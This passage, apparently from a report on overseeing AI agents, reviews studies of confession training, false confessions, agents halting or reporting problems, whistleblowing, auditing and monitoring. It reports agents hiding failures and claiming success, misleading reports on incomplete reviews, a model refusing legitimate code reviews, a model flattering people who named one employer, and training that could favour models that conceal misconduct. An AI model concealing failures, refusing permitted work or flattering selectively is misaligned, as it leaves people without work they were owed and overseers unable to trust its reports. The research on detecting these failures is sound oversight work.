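In situations designed to induce misbehaviour, such as impossible problems, the trained model confessed much more often than the ordinary one. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes the rate of missed misconduct as low. The separate reward seems to matter. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) tested a model that was asked for a second record but not trained to be honest in it, and that record repeated the content of the main report.

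A model can't confess to a mistake it hasn't detected. The agent that wrongly concluded it had repaired the database could not report the failure until the user came back. The Center for AI Safety warns that confessions may also stop working if a company uses them to train models not to misbehave, because this training could favour models that hide their misconduct as well as models that behave well.

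Honesty training may not carry over to new kinds of work either. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI responded to false claims from an earlier model, o3, by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that, yet 94 percent of their incomplete reviews were misleading.

Some confessions are false. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports how models answered questions about four faults, such as inventing citations. Llama 3.3, an ordinary model that nobody had trained to have these faults, confessed to them in 17.5 to 20 percent of its answers. Two other models did so in at most 2.5 percent. After a confession, someone should therefore check the log, where they can confirm whether the agent skipped a file or faked a result.

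### Agents that stop or complain

An agent can halt and ask for help, as an assembly-line worker does by pulling the andon cord. There is little evidence on how often agents halt or report a problem when they should, or how often they do so needlessly. Smyth and colleagues' tasks offer an indirect measure, because an agent that has skipped files should tell someone. Agents reported skipping files in only about 20 percent of the incomplete reviews.

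Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made both kinds of mistake. It refused all three code reviews because of its security safeguards, although the requests were legitimate. On the two tasks it accepted, it left at least one file entirely unread in all 40 runs and reported this in only six.

Telling agents to report problems helps somewhat. Guo and colleagues gave agents broken tools or missing files and found that some concealed the problem and reported success. According to *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, they also found that this was less common when agents were instructed to report problems. Such an instruction takes almost no effort to add, so it is worth including in every task.

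False alarms could still overwhelm the people who answer the agents' calls. Suppose agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day, of which 20 should stop. If the agents halt 16 of those, and wrongly halt 1 percent of the rest, people have to answer about 116 calls a day, of which only about one in seven is justified. At five minutes each, the calls take nearly ten hours. A company could begin by requiring a halt only for a short list of serious events, as Virginia Mason did with its first patient safety alerts, but it would miss dangers that nobody had thought to list.

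*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that organizations should protect, and perhaps require, whistleblowing by AI agents. Under the definition it uses, a whistleblower reports to someone outside the organization. It also calls for verification and protection against false reports. AI auditors and models have often produced false accusations and confessions, so it seems safer for an agent to report first to someone inside the organization who can read the log and is not the manager who assigned the task.

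### Compared with checking people

The great advantage of checking an AI agent is that the leader can repeat a case exactly, whereas a human clerk would remember it the second time. Treutlein and colleagues took single steps from past transcripts and had each model redo them. Human auditors also can't repeat a blind audit once they know the answer, but Anthropic can start any number of AI auditors from an identical state.

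An auditor can also change one detail of a request and keep the rest the same. One of the AuditBench models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. An auditor who suspected this could submit the same piece of work several times, naming a different employer each time, and compare the replies.

Reading everything AI staff produce is much harder than reading everything human staff produce, as the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack showed. OpenAI uses AI monitors to watch every use of Astra that involves tools, and says this takes significant computing power.

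An inspector who arrives the next day is also less useful when agents work fast, because an agent may already have deleted the only copy of a file. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 1,148 of the 355,942 actions in their sessions (0.3 percent) matched a pattern for commands that cannot be undone, such as deleting whole folders. That is about one for every five sessions, few enough for a person to approve each one before the agent runs it. The pattern would miss any irreversible action that nobody had thought to include, such as an email to a customer.
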